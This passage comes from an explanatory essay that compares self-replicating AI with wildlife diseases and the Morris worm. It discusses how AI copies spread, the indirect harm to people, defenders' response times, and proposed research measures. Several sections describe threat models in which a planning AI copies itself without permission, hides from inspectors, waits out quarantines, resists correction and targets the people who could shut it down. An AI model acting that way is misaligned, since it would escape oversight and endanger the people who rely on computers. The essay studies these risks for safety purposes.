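|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A frog with Bd | A computer that can run the model | Its owner can wipe the computer and use it again |
| Reservoir | Tadpoles that tolerate Bd | Neglected computers, or stored model files | A stored file does nothing until something runs it |
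| Vector | A mosquito with malaria | A network, or a person who installs the system | A person may spread it deliberately |
| Transmission | Spores swimming to another frog | Copying the system to another computer | Distance hardly matters |
| Virulence | How often infection kills the frog | How badly the copies disrupt the computer | Harm to people depends on the computer's job |

The comparison with pathogens is weakest here because people aren't the hosts of self-replicating AI. Bd uses a frog's skin as food and shelter, so it can't grow on the frog without damaging it. An AI copy uses a computer, and it could run for years without affecting anyone's health. People would therefore be more like the moths that lost the American chestnut, or the families that may have lost infants after white-nose syndrome killed bats, than like the frogs.

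Indirect harm can still be severe, depending on what alternatives people have. Some of the insects that fed on chestnuts survived because they could also feed on other trees. A city whose water system depends on a single control centre is in more danger than one whose staff can also run the pumps by hand. Indirect harm is also harder to trace, as the dispute over infant deaths and bats shows, so people might not realise at first that AI copies were the cause.

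The difference also removes a form of protection. A pathogen that depends on one species runs short of hosts as that species declines. If AI copies disrupted food or medical supplies, the deaths would not directly reduce the number of computers. In that respect, the computers would be like a disease reservoir, because they would sustain the copies even as people were harmed.

### Does dependence on people make AI safer?

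The copies would still depend on people in another way, because people provide the electricity, cooling and repairs that computers need. If so many people died or stopped working that power stations shut down, the copies would stop too. This resembles the density threshold that usually stops a disease before it kills its last host.

A threshold makes it more likely that some people would survive, but it doesn't prevent a disaster, since a very contagious disease can kill nearly all its hosts before it dies out. Computers could also keep running for some time after people started being harmed. The protection would disappear if machines could eventually run power stations and make replacement parts without people.

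Copies of a large model also need much more powerful hardware than an ordinary computer virus does. Even the smaller Qwen models in the Palisade tests ran on a powerful data-centre processor. This restricts the number of possible hosts, and the companies that own such processors have a financial reason to notice unauthorised use. The restriction will weaken if developers make capable models that run on cheaper computers.

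### Can people respond faster than AI can spread?

Frogs need generations to evolve resistance, but programmers can fix a security flaw in hours. Less than 12 hours after the Morris worm appeared, a team at Berkeley published the first instructions for stopping it. The worm could run on only two types of computer, so most of the network was never at risk.

That response depended partly on the network the worm had clogged. An anonymous warning, sent at Morris's request, took more than a day to get through. Some sites disconnected themselves to keep the worm out, but this also blocked the instructions for removing it. Spafford reports that some were still offline three weeks later. Quarantine works for computers as it does for salamanders, but it can cut people off from services they need.

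Software also spreads much faster than wildlife diseases such as chytrid fungus, which took years to move from Costa Rica into Panama. The Morris worm infected a computer at MIT at about 6 p.m., and staff at Stanford, on the other side of the country, had found it by 9 p.m. White and colleagues expected that defences against future network viruses would probably have to respond faster than people can.

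People can also alter software on purpose. Bd changes through mutation and the mixing of strains, and most changes don't help it. Someone who wanted an AI system to spread could remove its safeguards or connect it to better tools. Unlike the Morris worm, an AI agent may also be able to adapt to unfamiliar computers by itself. The Palisade agents succeeded against several kinds of test machine without instructions for each one.

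A more general reason for optimism is that no disease has wiped out humanity. Billions of people live across six continents, whereas most of the species that diseases have eliminated were rare or lived in small areas. But surviving past diseases is only weak evidence that humanity would survive a new kind of threat, since the golden toad also survived every disease it met before the one that probably wiped it out.

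### Does planning make the comparison misleading?

Some of the most serious concerns about AI involve systems that plan, which no pathogen can do. Uuk and colleagues explain the theory behind these concerns, which is that an agent with almost any goal could find it useful to gain resources, keep itself running and resist interference. They argue that a system that resists correction is "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that is merely unpredictable. If so, epidemic models could give people false confidence, because a planning system, unlike myrtle rust, might deliberately hide from an inspector or wait until a quarantine ends.

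Planning could also reduce accidental harm. A system that took its dependence on power stations into account would have a reason to keep them running, and one aiming to avoid attention would try not to overload computers. But it might also have a reason to act against the people who could shut it down. Those people would be targets even if the system had no malice toward them, and the argument about harm without a target would no longer apply.

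The pathogen model is therefore a poor guide to how a planning system would respond to people. But something that can plan can also cause harm as a side effect. The settlers who cleared Hawaiʻi's lowland forests could plan, and they destroyed the habitat of birds they had no wish to harm. For an AI system that can plan, habitat loss may be a better comparison than disease.

It is uncertain how far current systems fit this description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI systems did not consistently show the abilities needed for loss of control in practical use. Those that showed such behaviour in laboratories usually failed in basic ways or were easy to detect. An AI system that can copy itself but plans badly is probably more like the Morris worm than a scheming opponent.

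### What evidence would help?

The most useful measurement would be R0 under realistic conditions, meaning how many working copies each copy makes before people find and remove it. Success rates on easy, undefended machines are not enough to estimate this. Researchers would also need to know how well AI systems perform against normal defences and how long organisations take to notice them.

Researchers could test whether the pathogen model fits by watching how copies of a self-replicating AI respond when people start removing them from a sealed network. If the copies behave like a pathogen, they will carry on as before, and any change will come from variants that happen to survive. If they can plan, they may move, hide or slow down as soon as they detect the removals. Researchers could also let copies compete over many generations and check whether the successful ones use more or less of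 the computers' capacity.

The third kind of evidence concerns people rather than AI. Hospitals, water companies and power companies could run exercises to see how long they can operate without most of their computers. The results would be useful in a real computer failure, whether or not AI caused it.

Some of the evidence may never be available. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers can't responsibly test the most dangerous abilities in fully realistic conditions. They recommend that governments support systems for reporting incidents, but warn that people might not detect the worst incidents or identify their cause.
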